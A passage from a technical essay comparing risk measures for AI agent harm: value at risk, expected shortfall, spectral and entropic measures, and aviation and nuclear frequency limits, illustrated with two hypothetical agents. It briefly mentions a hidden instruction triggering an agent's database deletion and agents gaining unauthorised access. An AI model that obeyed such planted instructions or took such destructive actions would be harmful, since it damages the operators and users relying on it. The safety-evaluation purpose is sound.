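and the harm score rises to 0.675. The agent has become worse on 90 tasks and better on none.

The expected severity over all 1,000 tasks correctly rises from 0.010 to 0.0325, and the study's combined safety score correctly falls from 0.99 to 0.9675. The problem arises only when someone reads the harm score alone. It also occurs when violations are removed. A developer who fixed the 90 mild violations and left the ten serious ones would see the harm score drop from 0.675 to 0. Newer models in the study broke constraints less often, so comparing harm scores across generations could make real progress look like decline.

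Agent B's average loss among harmful tasks can also fall when B does more harm. That average is about 22, compared with 10 for A. If B also caused a loss of 1 on another 5% of tasks, its average would fall to about 4.2, and B would appear less dangerous than A.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, avoids the problem by averaging severity over every run. With a contact-force limit of 200 newtons, a pass-or-fail check gives the same result for 201 newtons as for 500. The benchmark therefore gives each run a severity between 0 and 1, based on its worst violation, and gives safe runs 0. The average equals the share of unsafe runs multiplied by the average severity among them. An evaluator can publish both factors to show what goes wrong, but should rank systems by their product.

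Expected shortfall is monotone, but a careless version of it, the average of losses above value at risk, is not. At 99.9%, that average is 1,100 for B. Suppose that 0.05% of all tasks now cause a loss of 11 instead of 10. Value at risk is still 10, so the average now includes the losses of 11 and drops to 192.5. The correct expected shortfall rises from 119 to 119.5.

### Subadditivity and separate approvals

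Suppose two tasks each cause a loss of 100 with probability 0.9%, independently of each other. Each task alone is harmless 99.1% of the time, so its 99% value at risk is 0. The probability that both are harmless is 0.991², or 98.2%, which is below 99%. The 99% value at risk of the two together is therefore 100, although their individual values at risk add up to 0.

Expected shortfall, by contrast, satisfies the axiom in this example. Each task has a 99% expected shortfall of 0.9/0.01 = 90. For the pair, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.0081% in which both fail, with a loss of 200, and 0.9919% in which one fails, with a loss of 100. The average loss across these cases is about 101, well below 180, the sum of the two tasks' expected shortfalls.

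*The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) points out that the example works for any two failures whose individual probabilities are small enough to fall outside the confidence level but whose combined probability is not. Value at risk is subadditive at the usual levels when losses are normally distributed, but this is of some use to a bank and very little use to someone testing agents. Two independent tasks by Agent B are enough to violate subadditivity, since each has a 99% value at risk of 0 but together they have a value at risk of 10. The corresponding expected shortfalls are 20 for each task and about 32 for the two together.

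Subadditivity matters in practice when a different team assesses each deployment and a central office has to judge the total risk. If every team reports expected shortfall at the same level, the office can add the reports to get an upper limit on the expected shortfall of all the deployments combined, without knowing how their failures are related. Adding values at risk gives no such limit, because a hundred teams can each report zero even when at least one deployment is almost certain to cause harm.

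Value at risk can also make tasks look safer when their failures become perfectly correlated. Suppose the two tasks always fail together, as they might after a common shock. The pair now loses 200 with probability 0.9%, so its 99% value at risk falls from 100 to 0. Its expected shortfall rises from about 101 to 180, the sum of the two tasks' individual expected shortfalls.

The axiom assumes that the combined harm of two exposures is L₁ + L₂. This holds for two mistaken refunds but may fail when agents interact. For example, one agent might publish the address of an internal server while another leaves a default password in place. Each mistake alone may do no damage, but together they let a stranger in. Changing the risk measure doesn't fix this, because L₁ and L₂ don't include the extra harm. The evaluator has to define a loss for the combined system.

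### Is ten times the harm ten times as bad?

Positive homogeneity seems reasonable for a change of unit, since converting losses from dollars to cents should multiply every figure by 100. It is more contentious when applied to the size of the harm, because many people would regard a leak of a million medical records as more than ten times as bad as a leak of 100,000.

Föllmer and Weber raise a related objection. In finance, a position is acceptable if its risk is zero or less, with expected gains offsetting possible losses. If the measure is homogeneous, an acceptable position remains acceptable at any size, which they call questionable. The objection is weaker for agents A and B because their losses are never negative and an operator would set a positive limit, such as an expected shortfall of no more than 15. Multiplying the losses of any agent that can do harm would eventually breach that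 limit. The objection applies in full if the loss is incremental, so that savings on routine work can offset harm. An agent whose savings kept its risk just below zero would then pass however much its savings and harm were scaled up together.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, drop homogeneity for another reason. They expect risk to grow faster than the deployment, because human reviewers become overloaded and different agents become able to damage the same systems. Both effects are plausible, but they change the losses, not how a measure should summarise them. If overloaded reviewers miss more bad actions, the distribution of L gets worse, and ordinary expected shortfall calculated from the new distribution will rise. Running ten tasks instead of one also differs from multiplying the loss by ten, unless all ten always fail together.

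An evaluator can treat severity in the same way. If a leak of a million records is 30 times as bad as a leak of 100,000, the evaluator can assign it a loss 30 times as large. Once L measures how bad an outcome is, ten times L is ten times as bad by definition, and homogeneity is harmless, but someone has to defend the scale. When the loss must stay in a natural unit such as dollars or number of people injured, an evaluator who is especially averse to very large events may prefer a measure that does not satisfy homogeneity.

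Convex risk measures were the result of relaxing it, and three groups of researchers arrived at them independently around 2000 to 2002. They keep monotonicity and translation invariance and replace the other two axioms with one condition, for any share w between 0 and 1:

ρ(wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂) ≤ wρ(L₁) + (1 − w)ρ(L₂).

Convexity means, for example, that splitting a fixed budget between two trading agents should be no riskier than the weighted average of giving the whole budget to one or the other. If a measure assigns zero risk to a zero loss, convexity also implies that multiplying all losses by ten multiplies the risk by at least ten, and possibly by much more. A convex measure that is also homogeneous is coherent.

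Convexity applies to shares of losses, not to the random assignment of tasks. If an operator tosses a coin to send each task to A or B, no individual loss is halved. The 99% expected shortfall of the mixture is 15.45, slightly above 15, the average of A's 10 and B's 20.

Some AI scores depart from homogeneity in the opposite direction. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) examines the software that connects a model to its tools. In each of three channels, it deducts 0.15 for each low-severity violation and 0.30 for each high-severity one, up to a total of 1. Two high-severity violations lead to a deduction of 0.60, while four or forty lead to a deduction of 1. The cap keeps the score between 0 and 1, but once an agent reaches it, further violations in that channel add no penalty, which is the reverse of what someone worried about large disasters would want.

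### Translation invariance and the missing capital

Under translation invariance, a sure extra loss of m raises risk by m, so holding m of cash in reserve lowers it by m. A financial risk measure with this property can be read as the amount of capital that makes a position acceptable. Nagaraj and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, argue for three reasons that harm done by AI agents has no counterpart to capital.

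One objection is that the harms have no common unit. A single session may leak a customer's record, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule. On this view, setting an exchange rate between these harms would hide a value judgement inside a constant.

Safeguards also work differently from capital. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs, but human review time cannot be converted into a better way of undoing mistakes. Nor do safeguards reduce losses by fixed amounts. Review stops an uncertain fraction of harmful actions, the ability to reverse actions reduces losses by a percentage, and an off switch helps only if somebody notices in time. In the paper's simulation of a customer service agent, the first unit of review capacity lowered the 99% value at risk by about $4,056 per session, while a unit near the top of the range lowered it by $589.

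The remaining reason is that some harm can't be reversed. A reserve of money can make up for a financial loss, but it can't retrieve a stolen dataset after others have copied it, so the only protection is to prevent the theft.

Courts and insurers put prices on injuries and leaked records, so a common unit is possible, though disputed. Some harms by AI agents are also monetary. If A's losses of 10 are mistaken refunds, a firm can hold a reserve against them, and translation invariance works as it does for a bank. Irreversibility is the strongest of the three points because it remains a problem even when people agree on prices. A payment can compensate someone for a disclosure, but it can't make the information secret again.

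### Risk as a set of acceptable safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single risk figure with a set. For an agent whose harm is X, they write

ρ(X) = { m : X(m) is acceptable },

where m is now a combination of safeguards and X(m) is the harm that remains with them in place. Harm is acceptable if the expected shortfall of each kind of harm is within its own limit and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is below a separate tolerance. A more dangerous agent has a smaller set, and for some agents the set is empty.

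The simulation varied two safeguards, review and reversibility, each on a scale from 0 to 3. With a limit of $2,500 on the 99% value at risk of financial loss, 53% of the combinations were acceptable. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility was enough, because some transfers cannot be reversed. No combination met the same limit on expected shortfall. Adding safeguards brought value at risk below $2,500, but expected shortfall levelled off above it because the few catastrophes that still occurred cost around $80,000 each.

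They go on to prove that, under certain assumptions, only prevention can make such an agent acceptable. Prevention here means making an action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent permission to send irrevocable payments. The assumptions are:

- Each kind of remaining harm is a sum of random losses, each reduced by a fraction that depends only on the safeguards.
- For recoverable harm, each extra unit of a safeguard removes a constant percentage of what is left.
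- Review and reversibility have no effect on irreversible harm, and each catastrophe costs at least an amount θ.
- Expected shortfall is the measure, and the possible adversaries form a finite list.

If a catastrophe has probability p under the worst adversary, the expected shortfall without prevention is then at least

θ × min{ 1, p/(1 − α) }.

With θ = $50,000, p of about 0.59% and α = 0.99, this lower bound is roughly $29,700, far above the limit of $2,500. The result is useful mainly because an engineer could do this calculation before building anything.

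The conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks such actions with probability q, the bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. In their simulation, a reviewer who saw a harmful action, catastrophic or not, blocked it 90% of the time. The simulated expected shortfall from catastrophes alone is about $148,000. Because these catastrophes have a probability below 1%, blocking a share of them reduces expected shortfall by the same share, so review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet the limit. That is demanding but mathematically possible, and whether it can be done depends on how good the reviewers are. The dollar figures and probabilities are illustrative, not estimates from real deployments.

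A simpler reply to the no-capital argument is that we can rank systems without translation invariance. If system A has a lower expected shortfall than system B, it also has a lower squared expected shortfall, although the square is not translation invariant. Any transformation of expected shortfall that preserves the order gives the same ranking. Föllmer and Weber describe risk functionals that drop translation invariance, such as the average of an increasing convex function of the loss, but still order positions from safer to riskier.

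Reading the figure as an amount to hold in reserve requires the axiom. If agent B has an expected shortfall of 20, a buyer can say that B's tail is twice as bad as A's, provided the loss scale is sound, but can't conclude that setting aside 20 per task makes B safe.

The set may also fail to rank two systems. One agent might be acceptable with heavy review and little reversibility, and another with the opposite, so neither set contains the other. Nagaraj and Lee choose the lowest-cost acceptable combination within a set, which in their worked example costs 8.88 units and prevents about 99% of the catastrophic class of actions. That minimum cost is a single number and could rank agents, but it measures how much it costs to make an agent acceptable, while expected shortfall measures how much harm the agent does as it stands.

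### Expected shortfall as protection against a shift in use

Tests never match deployment exactly. Expected shortfall has a second definition, known as its dual form, which relates it directly to this problem. Let P be the probabilities in testing and Q a different set of probabilities that might apply in use. Föllmer and Weber give the result, which for losses is

ES_α(L) = max over Q of E_Q[L], where no case is more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely under Q as under P.

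At α = 0.99, the multiplier is 100. The 99% expected shortfall is therefore the worst mean loss that could result if any case became up to 100 times more common. For agent B, the worst such shift is this one:

| Loss on one task | Probability in testing | Probability after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.09% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1,100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The mean after the shift is 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,100 = 20, which is B's expected shortfall. For agent A, making failures 50 times more common is enough to cause a loss of 10 on every task. No task can cause a larger loss, so A's expected shortfall is 10.

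When failures are rarer than the 1% tail, the worst shift in the dual form makes every harmful case 100 times more common, so expected shortfall is 100 times the mean harm.

It also offers another way to choose α. An operator who believes that no kind of task will be more than k times as common in use as in testing should set α = 1 − 1/k. If k is 10, α is 90%, and A and B both have an expected shortfall of 2. If k is 1,000, α is 99.9%, and the expected shortfall is 10 for A and 119 for B. Whether B's disaster affects the comparison then depends on how large a shift the operator expects, which is easier to discuss than a choice between 99% and 99.9%.

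A factor of 100 is sometimes too small. Anthropic's two rates of unauthorised access, one in 47,000 among transcripts with possible internet access and about one in 120 million among transcripts of many kinds, differ by a factor of about 2,600. The 99% expected shortfall measured on the broad traffic would therefore give no guarantee for a model used only for work like that in the narrower group, which would require a level of about 99.96%. An attacker can cause an even larger shift. If a hidden instruction triggers B's disaster every time, the disaster's probability rises from 0.01% in testing to 100%, a factor of 10,000.

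A multiplier also doesn't help with a failure that the test makes impossible. An agent without an email account in testing cannot send a damaging email there, so the measured harm from such emails is zero, and multiplying it by 100 leaves it at zero.

All coherent measures have a similar form, under mild technical conditions. Each is the worst mean loss over some collection of alternative probabilities, and Artzner and colleagues emphasised that methods based on scenarios are a universal way of producing coherent measures. A stress test that calculates the mean loss in each of five scenarios and reports the highest is therefore coherent. For convex measures, the formula includes a penalty c(Q) for implausible alternatives:

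ρ(L) = max over Q of { E_Q[L] − c(Q) }.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest reading the penalty as a measure of how hard it is for an attacker to bring about Q. The most dangerous scenario is then the one with the most harm after subtracting the penalty, which need not be the most extreme scenario. In their simulation, they fixed a set of safeguards that met every limit and then varied the attack. Strengthening the correlation between failures breached none of the limits on a single session, but moderately increasing everything at once breached all of them, with harm at 1.5 to 2.3 times the allowed level. A test team that varies one factor at a time could miss these breaches.

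### Spectral, entropic and worst-case measures

Expected shortfall gives equal weight to every case in the tail and none to the rest. Other measures weight the cases differently, and the weighting largely determines which axioms each measure satisfies.

| Measure | How it weights losses | Axioms it breaks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Equally | None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99% value at risk | All weight on one quantile | Subadditivity | 10 | 0 |
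| 99% expected shortfall | Equally over the worst 1% | None | 10 | 20 |
| Expected worst loss in 100 tasks | Smoothly rising towards the worst | None | 8.7 | 16.8 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.001 | Exponentially with the size of the loss | Homogeneity, subadditivity | 0.201 | 0.291 |
| Worst case | All weight on the largest possible loss | None | 10 | 1,100 |

A spectral measure is a weighted average of the quantiles,

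M_φ(L) = ∫_0^1 φ(u) VaR_u(L) du,

where the weights φ(u) are never negative, never fall as u rises, and average 1. Under these conditions the measure is coherent. The mean uses φ = 1 throughout, and expected shortfall uses 0 below α and 1/(1 − α) above it. Value at risk puts all its weight on one quantile and none on anything worse, so its weights do fall, and this is why it can violate subadditivity. Every spectral measure is also a mixture of expected shortfalls at different levels. An evaluator who could not choose between the mean and the 99% expected shortfall could simply average them, giving 5.1 for A and 10.1 for B.

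One useful spectral measure uses φ(u) = n·u^(n−1), which gives the expected value of the worst loss in n independent tasks. With n = 100, A's figure is 10 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 8.7. B's is about 16.8, of which 10.9 comes from the roughly 1% chance that the 100 tasks include a disaster. This measure has no sharp cutoff where the tail begins, and an operator who runs about 100 tasks a week can understand it without knowing statistics. But anyone who uses a spectral measure must justify a whole curve of weights instead of one number.

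Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply a wider family of measures to language models, which includes any weighted average of quantiles and so value at risk. They generate several candidate responses to a prompt and keep those that an automatic scorer rates below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff using a sample of responses that people have also rated, so that the chosen measure of human-rated harm stays below a target with high probability. The automatic scores need not agree with the human ones, but the prompts in use must resemble those in the sample, and the formal guarantee holds as the sample grows large. A strict enough cutoff can always meet the target, because refusing to answer counts as zero loss.

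Expectiles, which generalise the mean, are also coherent at suitable levels. Brehmer (2017) notes in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that they have a statistical advantage over expected shortfall for scoring forecasts.

The entropic measure is convex but not coherent:

e_γ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γL)].

The parameter γ sets the aversion to large losses. The measure approaches the mean as γ approaches zero and the worst case as γ grows. In the dual form, the penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. The measure therefore allows any shift but penalizes larger ones more, rather than ruling out shifts beyond a factor of 100.

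With γ = 0.001, doubling every loss multiplies B's entropic risk by about 3.4 and A's by 2.01. Critics of homogeneity wanted risk to grow faster than losses in this way, and it does so mainly for the agent that can cause a disaster. But B's figure is alarmingly sensitive to γ. Raising γ to 0.01 moves A's figure only from 0.201 to 0.210, but B's from 0.291 to about 194. Since γ also depends on the unit of loss, an evaluator who switched from dollars to cents without adjusting γ would cause a similar jump by accident. The measure is also infinite for some common models of severe losses, including the lognormal distribution from which Nagaraj and Lee draw the size of catastrophes. One advantage is that the entropic risks of independent tasks add up exactly.

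The worst-case measure is the largest loss that has any chance of occurring. It is coherent, and it is attractive where nobody can estimate how likely a disaster is, because it requires only a judgement of what is possible. But it does not fall when a disaster becomes rarer. B's figure would be 1,100 whether the disaster happened on one task in ten thousand or one in ten billion, and only removing the agent's ability to delete the database would lower it.

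## Separate frequency limits for each level of severity

An operator can set a separate limit on how often each class of harm may occur, with lower limits for more severe classes. This avoids combining small and large losses into one figure. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. The method only requires harms to be ranked by severity, so an evaluator can apply it to grades such as low, medium and high.

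### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its circular for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effects and gives an approximate limit on how often each class may occur, except for failures with no effect on safety.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
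| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each ceiling applies to a single failure condition, meaning one specific way the aircraft's systems can go wrong. The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the British certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion hours.

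The aviation ceiling of one in a billion per hour is therefore one failure's share of a total, and that share depends on how many ways the system can fail. If an AI agent had 10,000 separate ways to cause a catastrophe, each could meet the ceiling while the total rate reached one catastrophe per 100,000 hours. Nobody has a reliable count of the ways an agent can fail when it can write and run its own code.

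With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. If deleting a live database counts as a catastrophe, agent B breaks this rule however rarely it makes mistakes, because a single mistaken action can delete the database. A second check before any deletion would help, provided that it did not rely on the same model and fail for the same reason.

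### Safety integrity levels and nuclear curves

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industrial plants and elsewhere, sets limits on the failure of safeguards. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safeguard that acts only occasionally, these are the permitted ranges:

| Level | Probability that the safeguard fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
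| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose an operator will accept one deleted database per 2 million tasks. Agent B tries to delete one once every 10,000 tasks, so a safeguard may miss at most one attempt in 200, a failure rate within the SIL 2 range.

Nuclear engineers often replace the steps with a curve. In its guidance for new reactor designs, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry body, draws the curve by joining four points with straight lines on a chart with logarithmic scales (NEI, 2019). Severity is measured by the radiation dose at the site boundary over 30 days, in rem.

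| Frequency of the event per plant-year | Reference dose | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 rem | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 rem | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 2 million | 750 rem | 0.000375 |

The last column falls by a factor of more than 250, so the curve is much stricter about rare, severe events than it would be if it treated harm as proportional to dose. NEI treats the curve as a way for designers to see which events matter most and how much margin they have, rather than as a line between pass and fail. The curve applies to one event at a time, so separate limits cover all events together. For example, the total frequency of events with doses above 0.1 rem may not exceed one a year.

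Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sets dose limits that rise in steps as faults become rarer. For people off the site, its basic limit is 1 millisievert (0.1 rem) for faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years, 10 for faults between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for rarer faults. Steps are easy to apply, but a small change in a fault's estimated frequency near a boundary can greatly change its limit. For example, revising the estimate from 1.1 to 0.9 in 10,000 years raises the limit from 10 to 100 millisieverts. These frequencies are often uncertain by more than that, and the US regulator, the NRC, based the frequencies in its own curve partly on engineering judgement.

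For accidents that kill people, regulators often limit the probability of more than n deaths to C/n^b, where C sets how strict the limit is overall and b sets how quickly it tightens as n grows. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the limit risk neutral when b is 1 and risk averse when b is 2. With b = 2, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. The term "risk neutral" is a little misleading, because a limit with b = 1 doesn't cap the average number of deaths. Every tenfold increase in the largest possible accident adds about 2.3C to the average that the limit permits. With b = 2, the permitted average stays finite however large the accidents become.

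### The link to value at risk

A frequency limit is a limit on value at risk in another form. For any loss ℓ and probability ε,

P(L > ℓ) ≤ ε is equivalent to VaR_{1−ε}(L) ≤ ℓ.

If losses exceed ℓ with probability at most ε, then losses of ℓ or less have probability at least 1 − ε. VaR at level 1 − ε is the smallest number with that property, so it is at most ℓ. Conversely, if VaR is at most ℓ, then losses exceed ℓ with probability at most ε. Tangri and Calliess (2026) use this equivalence in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* to train agents under a safety limit. They also note that keeping expected shortfall below ℓ at the same level guarantees that VaR is below ℓ, but not the reverse. For example, Agent B meets a 99% VaR limit of 10 because it loses more than 10 on far fewer than 1% of tasks, but its 99% expected shortfall is 20, which exceeds that limit.

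Frequency limits for each severity level are thus equivalent to several VaR limits, as long as each one covers harm at that level or worse and counts all causes together. (Aviation's limits do neither, since each applies to one failure condition in one severity class.) Using several levels fixes part of what is wrong with VaR, because disasters too rare to affect a 99% VaR still count toward the limits for severe harm. But like VaR, these limits ignore how far losses exceed the highest threshold. This matters less in aviation, where the number of people on board and nearby bounds the harm from most accidents, than for a general-purpose AI system, which has no comparable bound.

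The ladder also has VaR's problem with adding up, since two tasks can each meet a ceiling that they break together. The remedy is to add the probabilities as well as the losses:

P(L₁ + L₂ > ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

The total loss can exceed ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ only if at least one of the two losses exceeds its own limit, so the probability that it does is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities, however the failures are related. A central office that wants to cap the overall probability at 1% can allow each task 0.5%, much as the British regulators divided their total among 100 failure conditions.

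### Agents A and B on a three-class ladder

Suppose an operator sets these ceilings, each for losses above the stated size:

| Class | Ceiling | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse: loss above 0 | 3% | 2% | 0.91% |
| Serious or worse: loss above 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophic: loss above 1,000 | 0.001% | 0% | 0.01% |

A passes, but B fails because its disaster is ten times as frequent as the ceiling for the most severe level allows. The operator can see what to fix from this result, but not from a single expected shortfall of 20. Agents can also be ranked by their largest ratio of frequency to ceiling, which is 0.67 for A and 10 for B.

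Whether a system passes depends on the limits the operator sets. With a limit of 1% on any harm and 0.05% on catastrophes, B passes and A fails. Checking a limit as low as 0.001% also takes far more than 10,000 test runs.

Training an agent to meet such a ceiling is difficult for a similar reason. A training signal that registers only catastrophes is zero on almost every run. Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a large loss using only the mean μ and variance σ²:

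P(L ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for ℓ > μ.

For losses of 1,000 or more, the bound is about 0.0002% for A, well under the ceiling, and 0.0122% for B, whose true probability is 0.01%. In tests on three simulated environments, Tangri and Calliess found that Canary was the only method that reliably stayed within its limit during training. But the bound is safe only if the variance is estimated correctly. More than 99% of B's variance comes from its one disaster in 10,000 tasks. If the data didn't include that disaster, B's estimated bound would be lower than A's.

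Financial mathematicians have turned ladders into formal risk measures. Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2012), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, generalised VaR so that the acceptable probability of a loss depends on its size. Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2020), in *Risk Measures Based on Benchmark Loss Distributions*, measure risk as the smallest amount of capital that brings a position within the limits set by a benchmark, which assigns a maximum acceptable probability to every possible loss. A ladder is the case in which that probability changes in steps.

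Under the first set of ceilings, B needs a reserve of 100 per task. This is small compared with the loss of 1,100 that B can cause because the reserve only has to reduce that loss to 1,000, the edge of the catastrophic class. Using a reserve this way is valid only if money can make up for the harm.

Separate frequency limits can also be inconsistent. Suppose the limits are 1.5% of tasks for any harm and 0.006% for catastrophes. Agent A fails the first limit with 2%, and agent B fails the second with 0.01%. But if the operator tosses a coin to send each task to A or B, the combination causes harm on 1.455% of tasks and catastrophe on 0.005%, so it passes even though neither agent has improved. This cannot happen with a single frequency limit, because the frequency for the mixture always lies between those of the two agents.

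Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines for fatal accidents are inconsistent and can produce unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm after weighting each accident by how bad it is. That would remove the inconsistency, but someone would have to decide how many mistaken refunds are as bad as one deleted database, and avoiding that decision is one of the main reasons to use a ladder.

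### Comparing whole curves

An evaluator can sometimes rank two systems without choosing a measure or a set of frequency limits. An exceedance curve shows the probability that the loss L is greater than x, for every x. If one system's curve is never above the other's and is lower somewhere, the first system is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. It then does at least as well on every set of frequency limits and on every monotone measure that depends only on the loss distribution, including the mean, and VaR and expected shortfall at any level.

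A patch that halved the frequency of both of B's failures would produce this result, and evaluators would not need to argue about α. The comparison also works for severity grades, because it uses only their order. An evaluator could check it by adding up the Princeton study's violation counts for each severity level, starting with the most severe.

Comparing the probability of exceeding each level of loss does not rank agents A and B. B is less likely than A to cause a loss above 0 (0.91% against 2%), but it has a 0.01% chance of causing a loss above 10, while A has a 0% chance. Because their exceedance curves cross, a measure can rank either agent as safer, depending on how much weight it gives to the loss above 10.

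A weaker test, second-order dominance, does rank them. An agent passes if its expected shortfall is no higher than the other's at every level, including level 0, where expected shortfall is the mean. Over 10,000 tasks, B has 110 fewer losses of 10 than A. In their place it has 109 harmless tasks and one loss of 1,100. The total harm is the same, but B concentrates more of it in one event, so A's expected shortfall is never higher than B's. Spectral measures are averages of expected shortfalls, so they never rate A as riskier than B either.

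This test needs a numerical scale of harm, but not a precise one. If B's disaster scored 1,000, B's mean would fall to 0.19 and neither agent would dominate. At any score of 1,100 or more, A ranks higher. So the operator only needs to establish that deleting the database is at least 110 times as bad as a mistaken refund, which may be much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

### Where catastrophe begins

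Setting a frequency limit for the most severe level requires defining where that level begins. Aviation uses deaths and nuclear regulation uses radiation doses, but a general-purpose agent can do many kinds of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy propose a boundary based on how much an agent destroys of what people value (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026).

Theorists often compare an agent with the best possible one, but an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. The worst possible agent is also a poor comparison because it would be malicious, whereas the usual worry is about AI that does great damage while pursuing something else. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest. They harm the animals without setting out to, and the animals would fare worse if people were trying to torture them.

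The proposal uses two other reference points. The baseline value, V_base, is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V_orth, is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, this future follows the probability distribution that the shortest computer program can describe, chosen independently of what people want. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

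V ≤ η × V_orth + (1 − η) × V_base.

The level η = 0 includes any outcome no better than the baseline of not deploying the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below that baseline. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out all the value that separates the baseline from a future unrelated to human preferences.

In one example, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one best square and one worst square, judged by people's preferences. People have already moved close to the best square and will tend to keep approaching it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the current position and 3.7 from expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to preferences is as likely to be near the worst square as the best one. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, since 3.9 is halfway between the two values.

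The grid makes the arithmetic easy, but losing 7.8 points on it is not a disaster. Marklund and colleagues therefore turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. If a player has spent a long time building a city, a very simple distribution would replace it with random blocks or empty air. Losing the city would be catastrophic but still far better than the worst case, which for a player who fears spiders might be a city of giant spiders. The argument is informal and assumes that no short program in an ordinary programming language happens to describe a good city.

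The definition was designed for theoretical work. It measures expected performance, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose an agent matches the baseline in all but one deployment in 10,000, and in that one it produces the orthogonal value. Its expected performance drops by only 0.01% of the distance between the two values. To use the definition in a ladder, an evaluator would have to calculate the share of the distance lost in each outcome, then limit how often that share exceeds η.

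Someone must also choose η and the boundaries of the world. Deleting a company's database without a backup brings η close to 1 if the world is that database, but barely raises it if the world is the whole economy. The proposal gives a severity scale with two meaningful ends, but choosing a cutoff still requires a judgement about what people are willing to lose.

### Numerical thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, rather than on how often it causes harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that acceptance criteria for the most advanced systems are most often capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The paper contrasts these thresholds with aviation's limit of one in a billion and with the UK nuclear industry's limits, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000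 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is whether a developer states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. A framework whose wording matches OpenAI's scored 0% on this criterion. It describes some severities concretely, such as a biological weapon that "could cause millions of deaths", but gives no probabilities for them.

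California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but uses the word "material" instead of a numerical frequency.

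The main argument for adding frequencies is that they tie safeguards to harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out circumstances that affect the risk, such as who might attack. Without a link to particular harms, it is hard to say how strong a safeguard should be. A fixed ceiling would also reveal gradual increases in total risk that marginal risk assessment can miss, because that method measures only how much risk a new model adds to a baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, every release can add a little risk, and no single comparison will show the accumulated increase.

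The main objection to separate frequency limits is that the frequencies are hard to estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a risk model covering every possible scenario would be extremely difficult to build, and recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios. It also offers a useful test for any threshold, which is that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. Capability thresholds may do better on that test than a guess about the annual probability of a catastrophe. People may also trust a precise number too much. Jamali (2010) warned of this even in reactor safety, where engineers have far more data and the physics changes far less from year to year.

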